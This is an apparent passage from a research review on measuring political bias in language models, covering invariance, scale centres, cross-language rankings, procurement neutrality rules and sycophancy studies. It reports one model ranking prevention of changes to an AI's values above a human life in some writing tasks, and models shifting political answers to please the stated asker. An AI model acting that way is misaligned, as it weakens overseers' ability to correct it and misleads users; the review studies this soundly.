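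### The same choice in five writing tasks

More recent evidence for local claims comes from varying what a model is asked to write. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models: two Llamas, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task given. Each could reason for up to 768 tokens before choosing.

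In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions, such as which has "better vibes" and which is more democratic. For each model and question, the researchers tested whether the choices differed between each pair of writing tasks. The difference was significant in 37% of 300 tests. On Llama 3.3 70B, they also varied the wording and the temperature. Changing the writing task made a significant difference in 37% of the tests on that model, compared with 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing the temperature.

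The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as saving a life, receiving money or preventing the model's own shutdown. From the choices, the researchers estimated a utility for each outcome, which is higher the more often the model prefers it. The order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But 61% of the outcomes moved significantly in at least one comparison of tasks, and the ratio between two outcomes' utilities was typically about two and a half times as large in one task as in another. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three conditions.

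These rankings order countries and outcomes within one model, so they don't directly test whether one model is to the left of another. Some of the changes were also shared, as all five models favoured Global South countries more than they did on average in the video script, and Global North countries more with no task. Those shared changes would cancel out in a comparison between models. But the amount of change differed, from 15 significant results out of 60 for the smaller Llama to 33 for Claude.

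A side experiment did rank nine models against each other. Each model wrote 2,500 texts, which the researchers scored for six emotions and five personality traits. They used Kendall's W to measure how well the rankings agreed across the five writing tasks. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.66, equivalent to an average rank correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of tasks. But most of the models differed by a fraction of a percentage point, so many of the changes in order were between models with nearly equal scores.

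Paraphrasing had a modest effect here, and Sakhawat and colleagues found a small one on the Political Compass. They used newer models than Röttger and colleagues, who had thought it plausible that later models would be more stable. The case for local claims now depends more on the task than on the choice of verb.

### How much invariance is enough?

One reply is that human groups often fail the same tests, and researchers compare them anyway. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) found equal loadings but not fully equal intercepts across workers in different countries. The study of RSS feeds also did not find full scalar invariance between Lebanese and British students. But *Building Resilience to Misinformation* (2026) found both equal loadings and equal intercepts for a media literacy scale in the United States and Singapore.

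If at least two intercepts per trait are equal, researchers can still compare groups by estimating their averages from a statistical model that lets the other intercepts differ. The crowdworker study recommends this and warns against comparing raw averages. Published rankings of language models mostly use raw scores, so this method doesn't justify them.

Researchers who run international value surveys have disagreed about how much this matters. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-invariance?*, called the problem overstated. They argued that when a country's average is near the end of an answer scale, its answers have little room to vary, which changes the correlations between items even if people everywhere understand the items in the same way. They preferred to check whether countries' scores relate as expected to other facts about those countries. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues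 (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that statistical models for ordered answer categories can handle averages near the end of a scale, and that correlations with outside facts are informative only if the scores are already comparable.

Both arguments apply to language models. GPT-4 Turbo's identical answers are an extreme case of answers with no room to vary, so we can learn little from the failed analysis about what the items mean to the model. The outside check is also easier for models than for countries, because a researcher can ask every model to vote on the same proposals and count the votes without assuming any hidden trait. So far that check hasn't supported rankings, as the Swiss referenda in Barmettler's study showed.

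Rankings can also be stable when no one has shown invariance. Sühr and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed, but their ranking stayed the same. They add that this holds only among models trained on the same data, whereas chatbots from different developers are trained on different data.

Another complaint is that claims limited to one test setting are of little use. "GPT-3.5 scored −3.2 in January 2024 when told to state its opinion and pick one of four options" is true, but people don't use chatbots that way. If every change of wording counts as a new setting, no result will apply to future conversations.

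Röttger and colleagues partly answer this by recommending tests that match how people use a model in a specific application. Someone worried about slanted opinion pieces should have models write opinion pieces, and a claim limited to that task would still be useful. Röttger and colleagues also recommend extensive robustness tests, and a claim can be as broad as the settings those tests cover. "Both models were left-libertarian in all ten wordings" is broader than a claim about one prompt. A researcher can report a ranking the same way, by stating in how many settings the order held and the smallest gap between the models.

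## Whether the scale has a meaningful centre

Calling a model left of centre means comparing it with a reference point, even if nobody names one. On the Political Compass, the scoring rule sets that point. Researchers can instead use a statistical convention or a group of people, but each choice changes what "centre" means.

### Where the Political Compass puts zero

Levy Yeyati and colleagues' conversion formulas add 0.38 to every economic score and 2.41 to every social score. These constants cancel when we compare two models, but they can determine which region a model falls in. Without them, GPT-4o's economic score would only change from −5.68 to −6.06, while a model with a social score of +1.5 would drop to −0.91 and fall in the libertarian region.

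This doesn't show that the constants bias the test, because the sums have no natural zero either. Suppose the test's makers gave 8 extra points to all four answers to one economic statement. Every respondent's sum would rise by 8 and, since the formula divides the sum by 8, every economic coordinate would rise by 1. Lowering the constant from 0.38 to −0.62 would restore all the coordinates. Debevc and colleagues met this problem when they reconstructed the scoring rule, because completed answer sheets show how many points separate the four answers to a statement, but not how many points belong to the statement and how many to the constant. So we have to look at which answers produce a score of zero.

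Random answers land at the origin on average. Debevc and colleagues could calculate this because their reconstruction predicted the coordinates of 50 held-back answer sheets with a typical error of only about 0.003 points. The origin therefore has a statistical meaning, whether or not the test's makers intended it.

The average score of random answers is a poor definition of the political centre because it ignores how extreme the statements are. A test might have two statements, "the state should own every company" and "shops should be free to set their own prices". The first is left-wing and the second is right-wing, so random answers average zero. Someone who wants an ordinary mixed economy will strongly disagree with the first and agree with the second, and so will score on the right both times. If we replaced the first statement with "the state should run the railways", the same person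 might score near zero.

The Political Compass has nine economic statements on which agreement is left-wing and nine on which it is right-wing. This balance keeps a habit of agreeing from skewing the economic score, but it doesn't establish where a moderate person would land. Debevc and colleagues add that the test has hardly changed since 2001, although some of its topics no longer divide people and newer controversies are missing. They see no reason to think that the origin matches average opinion today, which in any case differs between societies.

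### What a score near zero can mean

Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models: Google's Gemma 3 with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion. They ran each model at three levels of numerical precision, both without a political role and in each of five roles, such as a centrist or a left-wing libertarian. The prompts were in 14 languages and varied in seven other ways. With a role in the prompt, there were 134,400 possible combinations, so the researchers sampled 300 for each model, precision and role. They used Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a sample evenly over the options for each factor, so each language came up about 21 times in every 300.

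They then divided the variance of a coordinate $C$ over the sampled conditions $s$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \underbrace{E_s[\operatorname{Var}(C \mid s)]}_{\text{answer randomness}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s(E[C \mid s])}_{\text{prompt sensitivity}}$$

Answer randomness arises when a model spreads its probability over several options for the same prompt. Prompt sensitivity is how much the model's expected score varies between prompts. The researchers split prompt sensitivity further into variation explained by design factors, such as language or the wording of the instruction, and variation these factors don't explain.

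Language was among the largest factors and often moved coordinates by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The economic axis had more answer randomness than the social axis but less remaining variation, and the totals were similar. Lowering the temperature made each answer less random, but it also made the four largest models more sensitive to small changes in the prompt, so total variation hardly changed. Always taking the most probable answer therefore gives repeatable scores that may still depend heavily on the prompt.

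Debevc and colleagues combined four arrangements of the answers to deal with habits such as picking the first option. They reversed the order of the answers, the order of their letter or digit labels, both, or neither. A model that always picks the first option will strongly disagree in half of the arrangements and strongly agree in the other half, so its average score is (0, 0). A model that always prefers the letter A or guesses at random gets the same average.

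The correction removes a real source of error, but it also means that a model that pays no attention to the statements ends up in the centre of the chart. To find out which models did so, the researchers looked at each model's most probable answer to every statement. They recorded how often it was one of the two "strongly" options and how often it was on the left-libertarian side. These are the results on the economic axis:

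| | Share of "strongly" answers | Share of left-wing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B in the role of a centrist | 0.21 | 0.64 |
| Random answers | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The smallest Gemma scores near zero, but its answers aren't moderate. It mostly chooses "strongly" options and takes the left-wing and right-wing sides equally often. In both families, the share of left-wing answers rises with size, from 0.50 to 0.71 in Gemma and from 0.55 to 0.67 in Qwen. The simpler explanation for this rise is that the smallest models barely respond to the content of the statements, rather than that larger models hold more left-wing opinions.

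A model can also get close to zero by choosing milder answers, which earn fewer points. The largest Gemma did this in the centrist role, but it still took the left-wing side on 64% of the economic statements. A model that took each side half the time could get the same coordinate.

A score far from zero is better evidence that a model is responding to the statements, but it isn't conclusive, because combining the four arrangements doesn't correct for a habit of agreeing with everything. On the social axis, agreement points one way for 12 statements and the other way for 31, so always choosing "strongly agree" gives a score more than 4 points from zero. To allow for this, Debevc and colleagues calculated the share of libertarian answers separately for each group of statements and averaged the two. That average was still 70% for the largest Gemma, so a habit of agreeing can't explain its lean.

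The lean also depends on how the researchers obtain the answer. In a smaller English experiment, the models wrote a reply before choosing an option. Qwen models that reasoned at length scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when the researchers read the probabilities directly. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so these figures are rough.

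Debevc and colleagues conclude that coordinates are best understood as "relative positions within a static, historical framework". They still describe the larger models as left-libertarian, which assigns them to a region of the scale, but their evidence includes the models' answers to individual statements as well as distance from the origin.

### Why a statistical model can't find the centre

A researcher might hope that a better statistical method would find the true zero. Item response theory is the obvious candidate, because it estimates the positions of the respondents and the properties of the statements together. For a right-wing statement $i$ that respondents can only accept or reject, the standard two-parameter model is

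$$\Pr(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the respondent's position and $\beta_i$ is the position at which agreement reaches 50%. The discrimination $\alpha_i$ is how sharply statement $i$ separates respondents on either side of that point.

The probability depends only on $\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)$. Choose any positive number $c$ and any number $d$, and replace the parameters with

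$$\theta^* = c\theta + d, \qquad \beta_i^* = c\beta_i + d, \qquad \alpha_i^* = \frac{\alpha_i}{c}$$

Then $\alpha_i^*(\theta^* - \beta_i^*) = \alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)$, so every probability stays the same. For example, a respondent at −1 and a statement with $\beta = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 2$ give a product of −3. With $c = 2$ and $d = 4$, the respondent moves to +2, the statement moves to 5 and its discrimination becomes 1, so the product is still −3. The respondent is now to the right of zero instead of the left, and we could not tell from any amount of data which version is correct.

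Statisticians say that such a model is *identified* only up to a shift and a stretch. They fix the scale by choosing an anchor, usually by setting the sample's average position to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. The order of the respondents and the ratio of one gap to another don't depend on the anchor, but whether a respondent is left of zero depends on who else was in the sample.

Wachter and colleagues fitted models of this kind to their liberal, conservative and unmodified versions of ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model. They acknowledge that their tool measures bias relative to the versions they trained. They also call the practical use of their question-avoidance score "a comparative one". If they had trained a more extreme conservative version and kept the usual anchor, the average would have moved right and an unmodified model would have looked further left.

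They nevertheless describe the unmodified models as fairly balanced, because these scored between the liberal and conservative versions. This is a weak test of balance, since we would expect almost any model to score between a copy trained to be liberal and another trained to be conservative, even if it was much closer to one of them. The estimate of ChatGPT's leaning is also based on only about 820 of its 11,025 replies, because it avoided taking a position 92.55% of the time.

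Results from Debevc and colleagues show how two reference points can be more informative than one. In direct scoring, Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.73 without a role, −7.42 when playing a Marxist and +6.94 when playing a supporter of laissez-faire. Its score without a role is therefore 4.7 points from its Marxist score and 9.7 points from its laissez-faire score. This ratio of about one to two would stay the same however the scale were shifted or stretched. It is also fairly easy to interpret, although it depends on how the researchers described the roles and what the model associates with them.

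### People as the reference point

Most people who ask whether a chatbot is left-wing want to know how it compares with other people. Survey researchers can find out by comparing its answers with the public's answers to the same questions, as Santurkar and colleagues did with the Pew items. "Further left than the average American adult in 2024" is a clear claim that can be checked against survey data.

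The centre of a political scale depends on whose positions define it. Suppose one party's voters average −3, the other party's average +5, and the median voter is at +0.5. The midpoint between the parties is +1. A model at +0.7 is to the right of the median voter but to the left of the midpoint, so two researchers could agree on every number and still publish opposite claims about which way the model leans. Using the parties' legislators instead of their voters would give yet another midpoint.

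The centre also changes with the country and the year. A model that recommends public health insurance may be in the middle of one country's opinion and on the left of another's. If a country's opinion moves left while a model stays the same, the model will be further right relative to the public. A developer with one model for the whole world can't put it at the centre of every country's opinion, and it is hard to say whose average would count as the world's. The votes of real parties, which Chen and colleagues used, give firmer reference points within a country but don't remove these problems.

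There is also a statistical difficulty, familiar to political scientists who compare citizens with their representatives. They often ask citizens how they would vote on bills that a legislature has already voted on, then fit one item response model to both sets of votes. Jeffrey Lewis and Chris Tausanovitch, and separately Stephen Jessee, have examined when this allows direct comparison. Both groups must vote on the same bills, and those bills must relate to ideology in the same way in each group. But a legislator may vote against a bill to deny the other party a success, while a citizen with the same views would support it.

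This is the requirement of measurement invariance applied to the reference group, and one kind of failure is impossible to detect from the answers alone. Suppose that every statement has its 50% point at $\beta_i$ for people and at $\beta_i + \delta$ for language models. Then a model at position $\theta$ answers exactly as a person at $\theta - \delta$ would:

$$\alpha_i\big(\theta - (\beta_i + \delta)\big) = \alpha_i\big((\theta - \delta) - \beta_i\big)$$

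If $\delta$ is positive, the model will look $\delta$ points further left than it is. A habit of choosing whichever answer sounds kinder could have this effect if the kinder answer is usually the left-wing one. Researchers can detect $\delta$ from the questionnaire alone only if it differs between statements, because some statements will then fit badly. To detect a $\delta$ that is the same for every statement, they need other evidence, such as the model's behaviour in other tasks.

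Combining the data from people and language models can also hide detectable failures. If a researcher fits one item response model to 2,000 people and 20 language models, the people will largely determine the estimated properties of each statement. The language models will get positions on the human scale even if their answers follow quite different patterns. Estimating the statements' properties separately for each group and comparing them would be better, but that takes many more language models, or many versions of each.

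Human reference groups are still useful. A model that scores far to the left of a country's left-wing voters on several questionnaires is probably on the left by that country's standards, because $\delta$ would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion. A claim that a model is neutral is the hardest to support, because a small error in either direction would make it false.

### Neutrality in US government contracts

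The US government now requires some of its suppliers to make a claim of that kind. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for the language models that agencies buy. Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, issued guidance on how agencies should apply them, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). Contracts signed under the guidance must require compliance, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The guidance, dated 11 December 2025, expires after two years unless the director decides otherwise.

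The order is partly about what developers intend. They must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user has asked for those judgments or can readily see them. In principle, an investigator could check this from training documents without placing the model on any scale.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers that took effect on 8 May, goes further. Its standard clause requires that an AI system "not systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. A supplier could break that rule unintentionally. If the supplier doesn't fix a material failure within a set period, the department may withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or end the contract.

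Neither document gives a numerical limit or names a group of people whose opinions count as the middle. Suppliers have an absolute obligation, but the tests the documents mention are mostly comparative, so much of the evidence suppliers can offer is relative. Vought's guidance suggests that vendors test with pairs of politically oriented prompts, and suggests tools for comparing a model's outputs with each other or with those of other models. The Department of Energy also asks for prompt pairs, and for a check that the system still complies, at least once a year unless the department specifies another schedule.

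Prompt pairs do have a natural zero. If a tester makes the same request once from a left-wing perspective and once from a right-wing one, then subtracts one result from the other, a difference of zero means equal treatment. Anything that affects both responses equally, such as a generally cautious tone, cancels out. Anthropic uses a "Paired Prompts" method of this kind and has reported assessments of political bias for each of its models since Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025.

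But the person who writes the pairs has to decide which requests are equivalent. A request for an essay in favour of a 90% top tax rate is not equivalent to a request for one in favour of a two-point tax cut. An even-handed model might add more warnings to the first, and the test would then record a bias against the left. Matching requests by their distance from the centre would fix this, but would require knowing where the centre is.

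The clause's broad reference to any "viewpoint" is also hard to reconcile with the contract's requirement that the system be accurate, because an accurate answer to a question of fact disfavours any viewpoint that contradicts it. The documents don't explain how to tell a factual question from an ideological one when the parties disagree about which it is.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, has been drafting a similar clause. The first draft is dated 6 March 2026 and the revised one 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the revision requires suppliers to ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in line with the unbiased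 AI principles. Comments were due by 3 August.

A coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objected that the GSA's draft leaves "ideological neutrality" undefined while letting the government judge compliance with its own benchmarks. An administration could then press developers to change their models to suit its politics. The argument from item response theory supports part of this objection, because data alone can't determine where neutral is. Whoever designs the benchmark has to choose, and under this draft that could be the government, which is a party to the contract.

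### OpenAI's bias scores

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) makes both absolute claims and comparisons between model versions. OpenAI wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, five per topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. Its model GPT-5 thinking graded each response for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. The final score runs from 0 (perfectly objective) to 1.

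This scale doesn't distinguish left from right, so two models that slant their answers in opposite directions could get the same score. Its zero is the standard of objectivity in OpenAI's published rules for its models. Nothing has reached it, and even the reference responses OpenAI wrote to illustrate that standard scored above zero.

OpenAI nevertheless makes two absolute claims. It calls its models "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts, and it estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That percentage is low partly because it covers every kind of conversation, and OpenAI itself attributes it in part to the rarity of politically slanted questions. If, hypothetically, one response in 1,000 concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. The estimate also depends on the score at which a response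 counts as showing signs of bias.

The GPT-5 models score about 30% lower than their predecessors, but that percentage depends on where zero is. An error that shifts both versions' scores equally cancels from the difference between them, but not from the percentage. OpenAI gives 0.107 as a worst-case score for GPT-4o, and a 30% reduction would lower it by 0.032 points, to 0.075. Moving zero changes the percentage but leaves the 0.032-point difference the same. If the reference responses scored 0.05 and we treated them as the best possible result, GPT-4o's excess over them would be 0.057 and the newer model's 0.025, a reduction of 56%. If instead the grader had missed 0.05 points of bias in every response, the true scores would be 0.157 and 0.125, a reduction of only 20%.

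OpenAI also reports that charged liberal prompts reduced its models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did. That comparison requires the two sets of prompts to be equally charged, though it doesn't require the scale to have a zero. One liberal example asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die seeking asylum, and its conservative counterpart describes an invasion and asks why the military isn't making the borders safer. Readers may well disagree about which is more provocative.

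Even a simple difference in points between the old and new models is meaningful only if the grader treats them alike. GPT-5 thinking was both the grader and one of the models that scored better, and it may have graded responses in its own style more leniently. OpenAI checked the grader against the reference responses while developing the evaluation, but it also says it built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them. A later model could therefore improve its score by learning what the grader penalises, without becoming equally objective in conversations unlike the prompts.

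## Whether measurement errors affect all models equally

Ranking models is safer than placing them only if the shared error $B_c$, which a comparison removes, is large relative to the model-specific error $G_{mc}$, which remains. Two studies from 2026 tested several models under the same conditions, one varying the language and the other varying who was asking, so their results can be used to estimate both errors.

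### Two reliability coefficients

Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for tests of people, measures the reliability of rankings and placements separately. Suppose a researcher tests several models in $n$ conditions and averages each model's scores. Let $\sigma^2_A$ be the variance between the models' true averages, $\sigma^2_B$ the variance of the shared error, and $\sigma^2_G$ the variance of the model-specific error, with random noise included. The averages then contain two kinds of error:

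$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sigma^2_G}{n}, \qquad \text{absolute error} = \frac{\sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_G}{n}$$

Each has its own reliability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$\text{generalisability} = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + \sigma^2_G/n}, \qquad \text{dependability} = \frac{\sigma^2_A}{\sigma^2_A + (\sigma^2_B + \sigma^2_G)/n}$$

The first coefficient suits decisions that depend on the order of the scores, and the second suits decisions that depend on the scores themselves (Rast and Clayson, 2026, *Enhancing generalizability theory with mixed‐effects models for heteroscedasticity in psychological measurement*).

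If the models' variance is 1.0 and both error variances are 0.5, the results are:

| | One condition | Ten conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Absolute error | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Generalisability (rankings) | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Dependability (placements) | 0.50 | 0.91 |

The ranking is clearly more reliable than the placements with a single prompt, but the difference nearly disappears with ten conditions. There is no difference without shared error, since the two formulas are then the same.

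A region claim can be safer than a ranking even when the generalisability coefficient is the higher of the two coefficients. In the one-condition example, the absolute error has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, so a model three points left of centre would need an error of three standard deviations to cross the centre. Two random models from the group would typically differ by only about 1.1 points, and the error in that difference also has a standard deviation of 1.0 point. Neither coefficient reflects how far the models are from the centre.

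The formulas also assume that the researcher sampled from all the conditions that matter. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates errors that shrink when a researcher averages within one design, such as those from prompt wording, from the effects of fixed choices, such as the scoring method. Those effects shrink only if the researcher averages over several designs. Similarly, averaging over ten English paraphrases does not reduce errors that come from using English.

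### Five models in three languages

Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test to five models. With 62 statements and four runs, that required 3,720 calls, of which 3,711 produced usable answers. The economic score comes first in each cell:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65, −3.87 | −3.53, −3.23 | −0.87, +0.31 |
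| GPT-4o | −5.68, −5.28 | −5.75, −6.74 | −6.62, −7.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71, −6.09 | −5.81, −6.67 | −7.43, −6.92 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28, −6.03 | −6.28, −6.44 | −5.96, −6.65 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87, −5.35 | −6.59, −6.55 | −6.18, −7.39 |

The claim that the models fall in the left-libertarian region mostly holds. All 15 economic scores are left of centre, and 14 of the 15 social scores are libertarian, with GPT-3.5 in French the exception.

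The order is much less stable. On the economic axis, the five models run from left to right as follows:

- English: Qwen-2.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Mistral Large
- French: GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Qwen-2.5, GPT-3.5

Four of the ten pairs among the five models change order: Qwen-2.5 with GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Mistral Large, and GPT-3.5 with Mistral Large. The researchers counted similar numbers of reversals in the other comparisons with English, with four on each axis in Spanish and five on the social axis in French.

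These reversals are possible because the models' scores are so close together. Switching from English to Spanish moved a model's economic score by 0.80 points on average, while two models differed by only 0.58 points on average in English. That shift is small compared with the models' distance from the centre, which was at least 4.87 points in English.

### Which reversals are real

Levy Yeyati and colleagues warn that some of these models are nearly tied, so their order might change if someone simply repeated the test. Their appendix gives the variance of each score over the four runs, which we can use to check. If two models have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the gap between their four-run averages has a standard error of

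$$\sqrt{\frac{v_1 + v_2}{4}}$$

GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 are 0.59 points apart in English, with variances of 0.141 and 0.483. The standard error of this gap is 0.39, so the two models are only one and a half standard errors apart. Of the four pairs of models that swap order in French, only GPT-3.5 and Mistral Large have a clear gap in both languages, meaning a gap of more than two standard errors.

In Spanish, near-ties don't explain the reversals. Mistral Large has the rightmost economic score in English and the leftmost in Spanish, so it changes places with all four of the other models. All four gaps are clear in both languages, though the Spanish gap with Qwen-2.5 only just passes. (Four runs give a rough estimate of a variance, so borderline cases could go either way.)

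Comparisons between versions of one developer's model have the same problem. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, the economic score changed by −0.06 points in English, −2.28 in Spanish and −6.56 in French. Testing only in English would therefore show almost no change in OpenAI's models on economics, while testing only in French would show a shift of about a third of the scale. These three changes have the same sign, but on the social axis even the direction depends on the language. GPT-5.2 is 0.81 points more libertarian than GPT-4o in English and 0.77 points less libertarian in French, and both differences are clear.

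### How much of the language error the models share

We can estimate the variances in the formulas from the table of coordinates. An analysis of variance gives a mean square for models, one for languages and one for the remainder, which are 4.61, 0.07 and 1.93 on the economic axis. Then

$$\sigma^2_G = 1.93, \qquad \sigma^2_B = \frac{0.07 - 1.93}{5} = -0.37, \qquad \sigma^2_A = \frac{4.61 - 1.93}{3} = 0.89$$

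A variance can't be negative, so the usual practice, which *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* also follows, is to report a negative estimate as zero. Repeating the calculation for the social axis, and then for both axes without GPT-3.5, gives these estimates:

| | Differences between models | Shared error | Model-specific error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, five models | 0.89 | 0 | 1.93 |
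| Economic, without GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Social, five models | 2.95 | 0 | 1.85 |
| Social, without GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.20 |

These figures are rough because they come from only three languages and at most five models, but they count against the view that rankings are safer. The five models show no sign of shared error on either axis, so comparing them doesn't remove any. Both coefficients for a test in one language are 0.32 on the economic axis and 0.61 on the social axis. Random noise accounts for only about 0.04 of the 1.93.

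GPT-3.5 has a large effect on the estimates. It moved 4.8 points to the right on economics between English and French, while no other model moved more than 1.8 points in either direction. Rast and Clayson point out that the standard theory assumes the same error variance for everyone, and that a single reliability figure can mislead when that assumption is false. Here a single figure would make Qwen-2.5, whose economic score barely changed, look as unreliable as GPT-3.5.

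Without GPT-3.5, the results on the social axis support the case for rankings better. Spanish and French moved all four remaining models in the libertarian direction, and the shared error is larger than the model-specific error, so comparing the models removes much of the error. But their averages over the three languages all lie between −6.4 and −6.6, which leaves almost no difference to rank.

### Language, translation and wording

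A model might answer differently in Spanish because of the language or because the official Spanish statements differ slightly in meaning from the English ones. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore used the translation program DeepL to translate the English statements into Spanish and French. In Spanish, 55 of the 62 new translations differed from the official statements.

The general pattern was the same, with four or five reversals out of ten in each comparison with English. Of the 13 language shifts that had not depended on a few statements, 12 kept their direction and still did not depend on a few statements. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the economic left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.72 to 1.19 points. Three of Mistral Large's four Spanish reversals remained.

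The new French version also weakens the claim about which region GPT-3.5 falls in. Adding the reported shifts to its English scores puts it at about −0.03 on the economic axis and −0.39 on the social axis, which is almost at the origin, while the other four models stayed far from it.

The researchers then reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. In English, this moved four of the five models to the economic right, by 0.9 to 2.5 points. These four models share part of the error, since they moved in the same direction, but the largest move was almost three times the smallest. Sakhawat and colleagues found tiny wording effects on the same test, but they changed only the phrase that introduced each statement. Rewording the statements also reduced GPT-3.5's move to the economic right in Spanish from 2.13 points to zero.

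On a second instrument, the IDRlabs Political Coordinates Test, GPT-3.5 again showed no shift in Spanish. GPT-5.2, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral Large moved left in Spanish, but only Mistral Large had done so on the Political Compass. When the models were assigned Argentine political identities, Qwen-2.5 shifted between languages under several of them, and Mistral Large's shifts no longer stood out. So we can't measure one "Spanish error" for each model and subtract it from later results.

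Weeber and colleagues found that English-only political training shifted models almost uniformly across five European languages. The two results are compatible because, as Levy Yeyati and colleagues note, one round of training may carry over evenly across languages even if the rest of a model's development does not. They also cite a 2025 study of seven open models in 14 languages, by Gurgurov and colleagues, which found that larger models' scores differed significantly between more pairs of languages. If a model's size affects how much its scores vary by language, a ranking that mixes small and large models is especially likely to change with the language.

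### When the asker states a political identity

A model may also adapt its answer to what a question reveals about the person asking it, which researchers call sycophancy. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested how much this affects political questionnaires, using GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1.

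The first phase used no introduction, as in most earlier tests. Each model answered the Political Compass statements, 25 questions from Pew's Political Typology quiz and over 1,500 items from Pew's American Trends Panel. In the second phase, the models answered the first two sets again, along with the 500 panel items that most divide Democrats from Republicans. This phase had six conditions: one with no introduction, and five with an introduction as a progressive Democrat, a conservative Republican, a researcher at a progressive think tank, a researcher at a conservative think tank, or a university researcher auditing AI. The two phases produced 30,990 responses.

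With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. Their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 divisive items. When the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", that share fell to 14–43%, so every model was closer to Republicans on most items. The progressive introduction raised the share to 85–93%, and the university researcher introduction changed it by at most five percentage points.

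For the Political Compass, Törnberg and Schimmel averaged all the political statements on one scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right) instead of using the site's two axes. They give before-and-after scores for four models:

| Model | No introduction | Conservative asker | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.26 | +0.73 | +1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −1.31 | +0.50 | +1.81 |
| GPT-5 | −1.07 | +0.47 | +1.54 |
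| GPT-4o | −1.12 | −0.50 | +0.62 |

DeepSeek-R1 starts slightly to the left of GPT-4o and ends 1.23 points to its right. Four of the six pairs of models change order. The models start within 0.24 points of one another, so their original order means little, but GPT-4o's smaller response to the asker is a clear difference. On the 500 panel items, GPT-4o also moved less than half as far from the Democrats' answers as DeepSeek-R1 did, and averaging four sets of answers did not remove this difference.

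Changing the asker undermines claims about a model's region more than changing the language did. Five of the six models crossed the midpoint of the Political Compass when the asker claimed to be a conservative, so "left of centre" describes them only when the asker makes no such claim. Most of the error is shared, as every model moved right. Applying the earlier variance calculation to the four models in the table gives about 1.06 for shared error, 0.19 for model-specific error and zero for lasting differences between the models. The two conditions are extremes and not a sample of ordinary askers, but here too comparing the models removes most of the error without producing a dependable ranking.

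### What the default asker seems to want

The conservative introduction moved the models about eight times as far as the progressive one. Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that when the prompt doesn't identify the asker, models already answer as if the asker were left-leaning, so a progressive introduction adds little information.

To test this, they gave each model the 30 most divisive panel items and asked which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" before asking for its own. When the asker was not introduced, the models chose the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one typical of Republicans 11%. They chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time when the asker was introduced as a progressive and 19% when the asker was introduced as a conservative. In a separate exercise, 94% of the models' descriptions of the unknown asker mentioned a researcher, pollster, academic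 or similar figure.

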